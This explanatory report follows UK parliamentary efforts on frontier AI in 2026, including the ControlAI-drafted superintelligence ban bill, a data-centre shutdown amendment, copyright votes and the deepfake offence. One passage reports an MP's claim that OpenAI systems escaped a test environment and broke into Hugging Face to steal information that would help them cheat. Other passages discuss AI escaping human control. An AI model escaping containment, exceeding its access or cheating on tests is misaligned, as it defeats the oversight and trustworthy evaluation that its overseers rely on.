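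Lord Tarassenko described the bill he had entered in the ballot in a two-minute speech. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is part of a government department, and Tarassenko pointed out that a future government could close it or change its purpose overnight. His bill would have made it an independent body with statutory responsibility for testing models before and after release and for advising ministers and Parliament. He did not mention a duty on companies to hand over their models. His bill was probably the most achievable of the proposals on powerful AI, because ministers often say how proud they are of the institute and could have accepted the bill without regulating anyone.

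A Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign asked why the government had dropped its promise on the most powerful models. He said that regulation at the point of use left a major gap, because some serious risks arise while a company is still developing a model. His example was Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its dangerous capabilities, though another company might be less careful.

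The main weakness in the government's approach is that no sector's regulator has a reason to supervise a company that is training a general-purpose model or using one only inside its own offices. A medical regulator, for example, can judge whether an AI system is good enough to read scans, but it has no reason to oversee either activity.

The minister at first defended the policy without explaining why it had changed. A Conservative pointed out that seven minutes remained and asked her to use them to explain the change. She replied that AI has a wide range of uses, and that regulators understand the risks and competition in their own sectors. When another peer objected that people needed consistent rules wherever they came across AI, she said that consistency was not always the most important principle.

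Her answer was a decent argument against Holmes's bill, since a hospital and an energy company may well need different rules. It did not address the manifesto promise, which covered a handful of developers rather than every sector. The Conservative peer had made this omission easier by describing the promise as a commitment to cross-sector legislation.

### A new prime minister and a new reason

Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026, but the policy did not immediately change. On 16 July a peer told the Lords that the AI Security Institute had no power to compel companies to work with it, and asked when regulation would come. The minister again defended sector-by-sector rules, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When another peer asked whether the new prime minister supported this approach, the minister discussed regulators' funding and skills but did not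 mention him. Holmes again asked for an AI bill, and the minister said the government would act if it found gaps in the law.

On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Sobel chairs that committee, so within a week he had backed both a narrow ban and a much broader set of rules. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

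Narayan, by then promoted to Minister for Artificial Intelligence, set out the new position in a written statement on 12 October. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) accepts that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products. It also discusses AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the possibility that they will act beyond their instructions. Narayan promised:

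- a plan for responding when agents cause serious harm;
- more use of AI to find weaknesses in government software, after two trials had found and dealt with 1,352 of them;
- work on ways to verify what companies say about their AI systems;
- possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill already in the Lords, to cover the risk of losing control of AI.

A taskforce under Lord Vallance would report to the prime minister on the wider policy. In the statement, the government took the dangers of powerful AI much more seriously than it had in its answers earlier in the year, but it did not announce an AI bill. The statement also showed how much the government relied on goodwill, since ministers had spent weeks working with AI companies and the American government to keep the institute's pre-release access to new models.

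The following month the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in the UK's protections. They include the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop a dangerous one.

On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to regulate or slow down frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his main reason was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, although the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for such tests to become normal. Officials reportedly feared that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

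A backbencher would find Reynolds's argument harder to answer than Camrose's objection in 2024 that a law was premature, because waiting and trying again would not make American companies share their models with Britain. But Reynolds combines two risks, and a badly received law seems more likely to damage the institute's work than to leave British businesses without advanced AI. Companies have continued to sell AI in the European Union, which has an AI Act, though the EU is a much bigger market than the UK. They would lose less by withdrawing early access for government testers, because that access earns them no sales.

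Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind the November report, disagreed with Reynolds. He said Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

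## What would Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence do, and what happened to it?

Alex Sobel's bill would do more than set terms for AI sold in Britain. It would make it a crime to build superintelligence in the UK, to run it, or to do some kinds of research that could lead to it. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

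ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a 42-section draft written before the bill was introduced, contains the full text. It is unclear whether Parliament has since printed a version. Parliament calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without the word "Security", and Pinsent Masons quotes a definition that differs from the draft's by one word. These differences suggest that ControlAI made at least small changes before September. Sobel could make larger ones, as long as the printed text fits the bill's long title.

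### How the draft defines superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence usually compare an AI system with the human mind. For example, the American bill to ban it, from September 2026, covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability and any that could destroy or disempower humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

ControlAI's draft instead defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the British state, so a system does not have to be better than people at science or chess to qualify. Under section 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect the country. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence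 services and the police.

This approach avoids one of the government's usual answers, because a court applying section 3 would not have to decide what intelligence is. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

But nobody can be sure that a system could defeat the army until somebody has built it, and by then the ban has failed. The draft therefore also controls what it calls precursors to superintelligence:

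- Precursor resources are the measurable inputs that a developer needs. Ministers must put computing power on the list and can add others.
- Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers must list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money and other assets, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it with little or no real human direction.
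- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. Ministers must list automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems.

The skills are broader than their names suggest. Dangerous technology includes vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm" if they pose a substantial risk to the public. An AI agent that earned enough to rent its own servers would have the financial skill.

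### Offences, penalties and powers

The main offence, in section 7, is intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or to help others develop it, or recklessly disregarding the risk of either. Someone who acts intentionally can't escape conviction by showing that they meant to benefit people or followed a voluntary safety code, so AI companies' own safety policies would give them no defence to that charge. Section 9 makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligent system, and section 14 bans automated AI research.

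An individual could go to prison for life for any of these offences. The maximum fine for a company would be £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same as under the Online Safety Act 2023. A company that continued to offend could be fined a further 5% of its average daily turnover, at most, for each day it did so.

After a conviction under section 7 or 9, the court would also have to confiscate what the offender had used or produced, and normally order its destruction. Destruction makes sense for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone with a copy could run the model. But the draft applies the same rule to hardware, so a judge might have to order the destruction of a data centre's processors even though the government could put them to other uses.

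The ban on automated research would probably be the first part of the bill to affect AI companies, because it covers a way of working rather than a system that does not exist yet. It applies when AI materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Under the draft, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in a precursor skill does not count, but there is no such rule for research. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law even if an engineer only glanced at an AI system's plan before approving it at each stage.

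The Home Secretary would enforce the ban, which fits ControlAI's argument that superintelligence is a threat to national security. The main powers are:

- requiring large suppliers of computing power to keep a register of their customers and what they use it for;
- sending inspectors into business premises to test AI systems, without the company watching if necessary;
- ordering a company to suspend work that appears to break the law and contribute to superintelligence;
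- giving emergency directions, for up to six months at a time, to a company that may have broken no law.

The emergency power is the part of the bill most likely to interest a government that rejects the ban. The Home Secretary could use it when one of a system's precursor skills was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The Home Secretary would not have to prove that the system was or would become superintelligent.

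### A worked example: finding software flaws

Suppose a laboratory in London trains a new model that is much better than its last one at finding flaws in software. Companies want such models so that they can fix the flaws before criminals use them. Whether the laboratory has committed a crime depends on sections 5, 7 and 8 of the draft.

Section 5 defines the relevant skill as the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently. A model has this skill if it finds a flaw, writes an attack and gets into the system, even if a person supplied the computers or carried out the model's instructions. Finding more flaws for engineers to check is not enough. In practice, training that improves a model's ability either to find flaws or to break in is likely to improve both.

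If the laboratory set out to make the model better at breaking in, section 7 treats this as helping to develop superintelligence. The improvement must be "material", which section 13 defines as an increase in the system's ability that an expert would consider meaningful. A beneficial purpose, such as selling automated security tests to banks, is no defence, and the draft makes no exception for security research.

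If the laboratory was trying to make a model better at programming and also made it better at hacking, the court would have to decide whether the laboratory was reckless. Under section 8, the improvement in hacking is enough for the court to presume a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the laboratory failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable laboratory with the same knowledge would have stopped.

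Ministers would have to make regulations requiring precautions, including filtering dangerous material out of training data and not rewarding a model for dangerous behaviour. Breaking a rule connected with the risk would prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Obeying every rule would help the laboratory but not guarantee an acquittal, because the court would also have to consider any warnings or test results that the laboratory ignored.

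| What the laboratory does | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Improves a model that lists flaws for engineers to check | No offence, unless the model also gets better at breaking in by itself |
| Trains a model to break into systems unaided, to sell security tests | Intentional offence under section 7 |
| Trains a better programmer, takes every precaution and finds that hacking has improved too | Probably no offence, unless it ignored warnings |
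| Does the same but ignores a relevant precaution | Reckless offence under section 7, unless it has evidence to the contrary, and probably a separate offence under section 13 |

Staff could also be liable, because section 22 applies to any individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for someone else's offence. As a defence, they must show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A researcher who had seen test results showing that the model was getting better at hacking would struggle to meet all three conditions.

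This could discourage staff from running the tests or looking at the results. To prevent this, the draft would require ministers to create, within six months, a scheme that protects people who report accidental results. Whether the scheme worked would depend on how ministers designed it.

Some AI systems already appear to have the hacking skill in this example. Sobel pointed out in July 2026 that OpenAI's systems had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal information that would help them cheat. Once ministers had listed this skill, the draft would restrict further progress in existing AI as well as preventing a kind that has not yet been built.

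### Drafting slips

The draft contains several wrong cross-references. Section 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection only requires the Home Secretary to keep the case for the precautions under review. The offence is in section 13(9). Sections 18 and 25 refer to section 14(1), although section 14 has no subsections. Section 34 refers to section 36 for the meaning of "reporting period", but section 35 defines it.

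Late changes to the numbering probably caused most of these errors. In section 6, a sentence that should be subsection (2) appears as the last item in subsection (1), so three later references are off by one.

Read literally, section 20 imposes a fine for breaching a duty that only a minister can breach, and automated AI research carries no penalty. Judges can correct an obvious slip in an Act, but they are more cautious when the correction would expose someone to punishment.

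A committee could correct these errors in a few minutes, and ControlAI may have done so before Sobel introduced the bill. Even with an experienced lawyer's help, a campaign group lacks the teams of drafters and departmental lawyers who check a government bill line by line. A bill that ministers oppose gets no such help, so it tends to keep its mistakes.

Section 24, which protects whistleblowers, has a less obvious fault. It gives them immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is the part on enforcement, but the main offences are in two other parts. An engineer who helped with illegal research and then reported it might therefore still be prosecuted for the research.

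### Objections to the definition and the ban

Critics of the American bill argue that it would ban AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) says that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems have the traits the bill would prohibit. Sobel's central definition is less open to this criticism because no current system is known to be able to overcome the British armed forces, though his rules on precursors are more open to it.

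Supporters can reasonably answer that a ban has to start before a system becomes dangerous, because a court order to switch off a model may be useless once the model can overcome the state. But this means the bill would also limit ordinary commercial AI and make some security products illegal, which an MP voting to ban superintelligence might not expect.

The central definition, in section 3, also does not require a system to act independently, although precursor skills count only if a system can use them independently. A hostile state's hacking software could therefore meet the definition even if people controlled it at every step, provided it could get past the intelligence services and do serious damage. Most people would not call this superintelligence. The bill also does not make clear whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one. Both problems would be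 easy to fix.

The bill could also put the British state at a disadvantage. Its main prohibitions bind the Crown, so they would apply to the armed forces and the intelligence services. Neither could deliberately develop software that broke into enemy systems by itself, although other countries could. Supporters might say that a rule against a technology nobody can control should have no exceptions, which is a good reason to stop the Ministry of Defence building superintelligence but a weaker one to stop it building better hacking tools.

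Ministers have worried more about the economy. Lord Leong told peers in February 2026 that the government would legislate on AI where necessary but "without stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). In his September speech, Sobel agreed that AI promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but argued that superintelligence was different because it "would not be a tool". This distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may become better at medicine and at hacking in the same training run.

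A British ban would also not stop a company from building superintelligence elsewhere, because under section 38 there is an offence only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. A laboratory could move its British researchers abroad, and the country would lose jobs and influence without becoming any safer.

In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published by PoliticsHome in July 2026, Sobel argues that a superintelligent system "would not be a weapon a country could possess and wield". If he is right, a country that refuses to build one gives up nothing of value and has a strong interest in persuading others to refuse too. But if the builders could control the system, giving up the race could leave Britain at the mercy of whoever won it. Much of the disagreement about the ban is over whether the builders could keep control.

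Sobel also quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientific officer of the government's AI Security Institute, who thinks that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan". Irving knew the government's work well, and his statement is strong support for the bill's aim, though not an endorsement of its 42 sections.

The draft requires ministers to seek an international agreement that bans superintelligence, with inspections and ways to put pressure on countries that stay out. Ministers would have to hold or co-host a ministerial meeting every six months, report to Parliament annually, and prepare and rehearse plans for what to do if someone built such a system anyway. A government that disliked the policy could probably comply by arranging two meetings a year and reporting that they had achieved little. Ministers would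 have to work with the UK's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but could decide whether to involve China, without which a worldwide ban would not mean much.

### From a campaign to a bill

In November 2024, ControlAI began briefing British politicians about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The group started with no parliamentary contacts, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. ControlAI says it has since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

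Its supporters include Viscount Camrose, who resisted Lord Holmes's bill as a minister in 2024. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Sobel was already arguing for legislation in December 2025. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he reminded his party of its manifesto promise to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, and blamed the delay on "competing priorities". In March 2026 he worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a government bill that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

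His July article announced the bill for September. He wrote that it might not produce an international agreement on its own, but that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". That aim is realistic, though modest for a bill under which people could be imprisoned for life.

Sobel argued for the bill more on grounds of sovereignty than of science when he presented it on 8 September. According to Pinsent Masons, he called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. He told MPs that "we need to take back control", echoing the Brexit referendum slogan. This argument suited the House, since all MPs have views on national security and few can judge technical claims about AI.

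The government had already refused to support the bill that day, but Figueiredo reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. They therefore seemed to accept part of Sobel's account of the danger. The bill's emergency powers would fit such measures better than its criminal offences would.

### The letter of 11 September

Three days after the speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international ban, and to build "a coalition of the willing". ControlAI published the letter, and the *Guardian* reported it first.

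*More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and that 15 were former ministers. The signatories included John McDonnell from the Labour left, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service.

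The letter made it harder to dismiss the ban as one MP's eccentric idea. It was less useful for judging how many MPs would vote for the ban, because four of those five people sit in the Lords.

Support was also broader for the general cause than for the ban. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Sobel wrote that they also supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Little more than half that many signed the letter in September. Some of the others may not have seen the letter in time, but it is easier to agree that something is a threat than to support a particular criminal law against it.

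The timing was also unlucky, because MPs spent that Friday on the assisted dying bill, and its defeat was bound to be the day's main parliamentary news.

### What happened on 13 November?

The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. In late October, it was 12th of the 28 bills on UK Parliament's list for that day, just ahead of Chi Onwurah's bill on digital twins. A new housing bill from Andrew George was first.

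A later version of the list had only 22 bills, and Sobel's was no longer among them. The House therefore did not debate the bill or vote on it that day. He probably postponed it, as sponsors often do when a bill is too far down the list. The date may instead have lapsed because there was no printed text.

Even if Sobel's bill had stayed on the list, the 11 bills ahead of it would have left no realistic chance of a debate, and a government whip would almost certainly have objected to it at 2.30 pm.

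The bill was also not among the 28 that UK Parliament lists for Friday 4 December, 17 of which are in the name of the member for Christchurch. It has therefore had only its first reading. After 4 December, at most two of the session's Fridays for second readings remain, the last on 15 January 2027.

### What are its chances?

Ministers have moved closer to Sobel's view of the danger, but not to supporting his bill. On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that he was worried about AI that could soon improve itself without human direction. The draft bill's ban on automated research is meant to prevent much the same danger.

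In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Governments could sign up to that principle without banning anything. It resembles the international part of Sobel's bill, and an obvious next question for Sobel to ask is what should happen to a company that builds a system nobody can control. Within a week, however, the Business Secretary had rejected any British law to regulate or slow down the most advanced AI.

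Even if ministers stopped opposing the bill, its length would cause problems. It has 42 sections, eight of which create criminal offences. The assisted dying bill, which began with 43 clauses, spent 88 hours in committee. Sobel's bill would also need a money resolution, because inspectors, registers and international meetings would cost money.

The chance that Sobel's bill will become law this session is close to zero, well below the 0.5% for ten minute rule bills in general. The government opposes it, its text is long and contentious, and no debate is scheduled for the near future. A serious accident involving AI could change ministers' minds quickly, but they would then have strong reasons to write their own bill, as they did after one MP blocked the ban on upskirting in 2018, and to take only the parts of Sobel's that they wanted.

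## Do amendments to government bills achieve more?

Three months before Alex Sobel introduced his ban on superintelligence, he tried to add a smaller measure to a government bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect essential services, such as hospitals and power networks, from cyber attacks. Sobel's amendment would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. He didn't need a place in the ballot or a Friday sitting to propose it, because the government had already set aside time for the bill.

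No private member's bill on AI has become law since 2023, but peers have used an amendment to get at least one AI measure into law, making it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults. Other amendments achieved much less.

### Why an amendment does not run out of time

A government bill will "almost certainly" become law by the end of the session or carry over into the next, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26*. MPs debated the principle of the cyber bill in January 2026, and it went through committee in February. When the session ended that spring, unfinished private members' bills lapsed, but the cyber bill carried over and resumed at report stage in May.

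Ministers also have to respond when an MP or peer moves an amendment, normally by explaining to the House why the government will or will not accept it. The same idea can come up again at the next stage and then in the other House, so ministers may have to defend a weak answer several times.

The Lords is usually the better place to propose an amendment. In the Commons, the Speaker chooses which amendments MPs debate at report stage, and the government can normally win any vote. Peers can debate any relevant amendment that one of them tables. No party has a majority in the Lords, and governments often lose votes there.

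If the Lords change a bill, the two Houses still have to agree on a single text. They send the bill back and forth in an exchange known as ping-pong:

1. The Commons accept the Lords' change, reject it, or offer an alternative.
2. The Lords accept the Commons' answer, insist on their own version, or propose something else.
3. The exchange continues until both Houses agree, sometimes with only a day between rounds.

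If each House insists on its own version and neither offers an alternative, the whole bill normally falls. This gives peers some leverage, since ministers who want the rest of the bill may make a concession to save it. Peers usually reword an amendment before sending it back so that the bill doesn't fall.

### Scope, money and the Commons majority

An amendment has to be relevant to the bill. Sobel could propose an emergency shutdown as an amendment to a bill about computer networks, but he could not have used the same bill to ban all work on superintelligence. Ministers can therefore prevent amendments on a subject by drafting a bill narrowly or by not introducing one.

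Peers met this problem with the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill of 2024–25 about how organisations share and use data. In *Amendment 59*, a speech at the bill's report stage, Lord Holmes complained that AI was absent from the bill "by government design". He found it even stranger that the bill had little to do with data centres. He used his amendment to ask about the classification of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

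Ministers also kept the cyber bill narrow. One told MPs that it focused on essential services because their failure could pose an imminent threat to life, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. The bill therefore did not cover retailers, although a cyber attack had stopped Marks & Spencer from selling online for months.

Even an amendment within scope may get little attention. On 16 June 2026, MPs debated Sobel's clause together with 18 other new clauses and 28 amendments, 21 of them from the government. The subjects ranged from food supply to the security of voter registers.

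The most important limit on Lords amendments is the government's majority in the Commons. If ministers oppose an amendment, they can ask MPs to remove it, and MPs nearly always do. The Commons can also reject an amendment because it would cost public money. By convention, the Lords do not then insist on the same amendment, though they may propose a different one. Most peers accept that an unelected House should eventually give way.

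### A power to shut down data centres

Sobel proposed new clause 12, which had 11 co-sponsors by 3 June: seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). They included Dawn Butler and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes Sobel's warning that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

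The text of the clause is more restrained. A minister could have ordered a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused this or contributed to it;
- the result posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

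The minister could then have shut down either the data centre or the AI system. Parliament would have received a report within seven days giving the reasons. If officials had used the accompanying enforcement powers to close premises or turn off machines themselves, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

The clause would also have required data centres to have equipment that could carry out a shutdown, a secure line to the government and regular emergency exercises. This was probably the most useful part of the clause, because an order to switch off a data centre does little good if the staff have never practised doing it. It was also the part most likely to cost the industry money.

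The clause allowed but did not require the government to create the power by regulations, so ministers who disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and never created the power. They would still have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause an AI emergency.

The clause also had a serious gap, because it counted an AI system as "used or deployed" only if the system was available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. If a company's new model had escaped during testing and attacked the electricity grid, the minister might have had no power to act, because nobody outside the company would have been using it. The clause would have covered the same attack by a popular AI agent running in a British data centre.

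The clause mentioned "superintelligent AI" only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly reports, as one example of systems that could escape human oversight and threaten national security. The shutdown power did not depend on the term. ControlAI's claim that the clause could have made Britain the first country to define superintelligence in law therefore seems overstated.

### From the Commons to the Lords

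Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text of the June debate. The Liberal Democrats, who led on the opposition amendments, urged MPs to vote for a strategy to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. It is unclear whether Sobel pressed his clause to a vote, but the bill went to the Lords the next day without it.

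Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea there. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by early September, peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Critics replied that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. Their criticism was reasonable, because a minister in London cannot switch off a data centre in Virginia, even if a British hospital depends on it.

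Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, where the Lords committee stage took place, so an amendment there can only draw out the government's position. According to UK Parliament, Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, used one amendment to ask whether the bill's definition of a digital service should include "an AI product or service".

Ministers did not accept the shutdown power. Their argument for a narrow bill only partly applied to it, because the bill already covered large data centres as essential services. They had a better argument in Part 4 of the bill, which lets ministers direct regulated organisations in the interests of national security. Such directions might cover some of the emergencies Sobel had in mind, but they would not necessarily come with the drills and equipment needed to make a shutdown work.

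### What the government offered instead

In October, Narayan raised the possibility of changing the bill, for example to cover the reporting of near misses. Ben Spencer, a Conservative frontbencher, had proposed something similar in committee in February. His amendment would have made organisations say whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if they had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

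The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult the industry and set out the details later in secondary legislation.

Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers run tests, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the rules as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith's summary does not include a power to shut down data centres.

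These descriptions are hard to reconcile with the government's wider policy. In early December, the Business Secretary opposed legally requiring independent tests of new models before release, though he may have meant a general law rather than one about suppliers to essential services. A lot will depend on the regulations, which ministers could keep modest even under a broad power.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is convincing in any case, because the government tabled the clause a week before what was probably the only real chance to debate it. A backbencher who had spent two years asking for an AI bill might reasonably object that the government found time for this clause but not for a proper debate about it.

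Smith also fears that regulation would delay British access to new AI, and cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no AI law at the time, so an AI law cannot explain the 7%. The difference between 7% and 11% is a better guide to how many more releases a British law might delay or prevent, though the EU's law covers far more than essential services.

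Another backbench proposal seems to have done better. In June, Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, tried to stop regulators from sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial. He described the cases of Jimmy Lai, a British publisher imprisoned in Hong Kong, and Ryan Cornelius, a British businessman held in Dubai. In October, ministers promised to restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain's Five Eyes partners. This would rule out sharing with China and the United Arab Emirates, the countries in his two examples.

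The cyber bill was not yet law in early December. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Sobel's campaign had helped keep AI emergencies under discussion as the bill went through Parliament, but ministers had not agreed to the power he wanted.

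### Five defeats over copyright

Baroness Kidron's amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill had much more support. AI companies had trained their models on books, music, journalism and other work without asking the owners. In December 2024, the government proposed to allow this unless the owners opted out. Kidron argued that owners could not enforce their rights, or opt out effectively, without knowing which works the companies had taken.

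Her first version would have made AI developers and the operators of web crawlers comply with British copyright law if they served the UK market, even if they had done the copying abroad. They would also have had to disclose what they collected. Later versions concentrated on transparency. The Lords defeated the government five times:

| Lords vote, 2025 | For Kidron | Against | What the Commons did |
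|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 | Removed the clauses in committee in March |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | Rejected the new version on 14 May, by 297 to 168 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 | Rejected it on 22 May, by 195 to 124 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | Rejected it on 3 June |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | Rejected it on 10 June |

The government rejected the May amendment on the ground that enforcing the new rules would cost public money. Kidron proposed different wording a week later and won by a larger margin. Ministers said they wanted to settle AI and copyright together after considering the responses to their consultation, and that a data bill was the wrong place to start.

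Kidron had an unusual advantage because the bill had begun in the Lords, so the government could not have used the Parliament Acts to pass it without the peers' agreement. If the Lords had held out, ministers would have had to give way or lose the bill. But few peers wanted to lose a long government bill over one clause. Her majority fell from 171 on 19 May to 105 on 4 June, mostly because 68 fewer peers voted with her. On 11 June, the Lords accepted the bill without her clause.

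The Act requires the government to publish an assessment of the economic effects of its copyright proposals and a report on how developers use copyright works. The report must cover disclosure by AI companies, licensing and enforcement. Ministers first offered to publish both within a year, but by the end of the exchange they had shortened this to nine months and promised Parliament a progress statement after six.

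The five victories achieved little, since AI companies got no new duty to disclose anything. But Kidron did gain time, because the government could hardly change the law before it had finished the report. When the report appeared in March 2026, ministers no longer preferred the opt-out plan. The campaign outside Parliament, which included Elton John and Paul McCartney, probably contributed as much to that change as the votes did.

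### How Baroness Owen's bill became law

Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, wanted to close a gap in the criminal law. The Online Safety Act 2023 had made it an offence to share an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, but people could still legally use an AI app to make a sexually explicit image of a colleague or classmate if they didn't share it.

Owen introduced a private member's bill in September 2024 to make creating such images a crime. It also covered asking someone else to make one, which often happens on internet forums. She wanted lack of consent to be enough for a conviction. The previous Conservative government's version, which fell at the 2024 election, would have required prosecutors to prove that the creator wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause distress.

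At second reading that December, peers supported the bill, but the government said it would legislate in its own way. Rather than wait, Owen had her proposals drafted as amendments to the data bill, which was already going through the Lords and was certain to finish before any bill that ministers had yet to introduce. Peers from all sides supported her, and ministers risked defeat on a policy they claimed to share.

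In early 2025, the government agreed to put the offences into the data bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025. The Act adds two offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales: creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, and requesting one. Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive, and offenders can go to prison. Owen therefore got nearly everything that mattered in her bill within ten months of introducing it.

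Ministers did not bring the offences into force until early 2026, after an outcry over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which users had asked to undress women in photographs. A sponsor who wins an amendment still depends on the government to bring it into force, unless the amendment sets a date.

### Why Owen succeeded

The three main campaigns produced very different results:

| | Data centre shutdown | AI and copyright | Explicit deepfakes |
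|---|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor sought | Emergency power, with drills and equipment | Disclosure of the works used to train AI | Offences of creating and requesting images |
| Law by early December 2026 | No shutdown power; bill unfinished | Two publications and a progress statement | Both offences |
| Scope | Narrow trigger, very strong power | A whole industry | One kind of behaviour |
| Use of existing criminal law | None | Little | Two additions to an existing Act |
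| Visible victims | None so far | Writers, artists and publishers | Mostly women |
| Cost | Mostly to data centres | To AI companies and a regulator | Small, for police and courts |
| Government's starting point | No commitment | Preferred a different policy | Had promised a ban |

Owen's proposal fitted easily into existing law. Police and courts already dealt with people who shared intimate images, so nobody had to set up a regulator or decide which AI models to cover. The offence applied to the person making the image, whom no important company wanted to defend. An AI safety law usually applies to the developer, which can warn ministers about lost investment.

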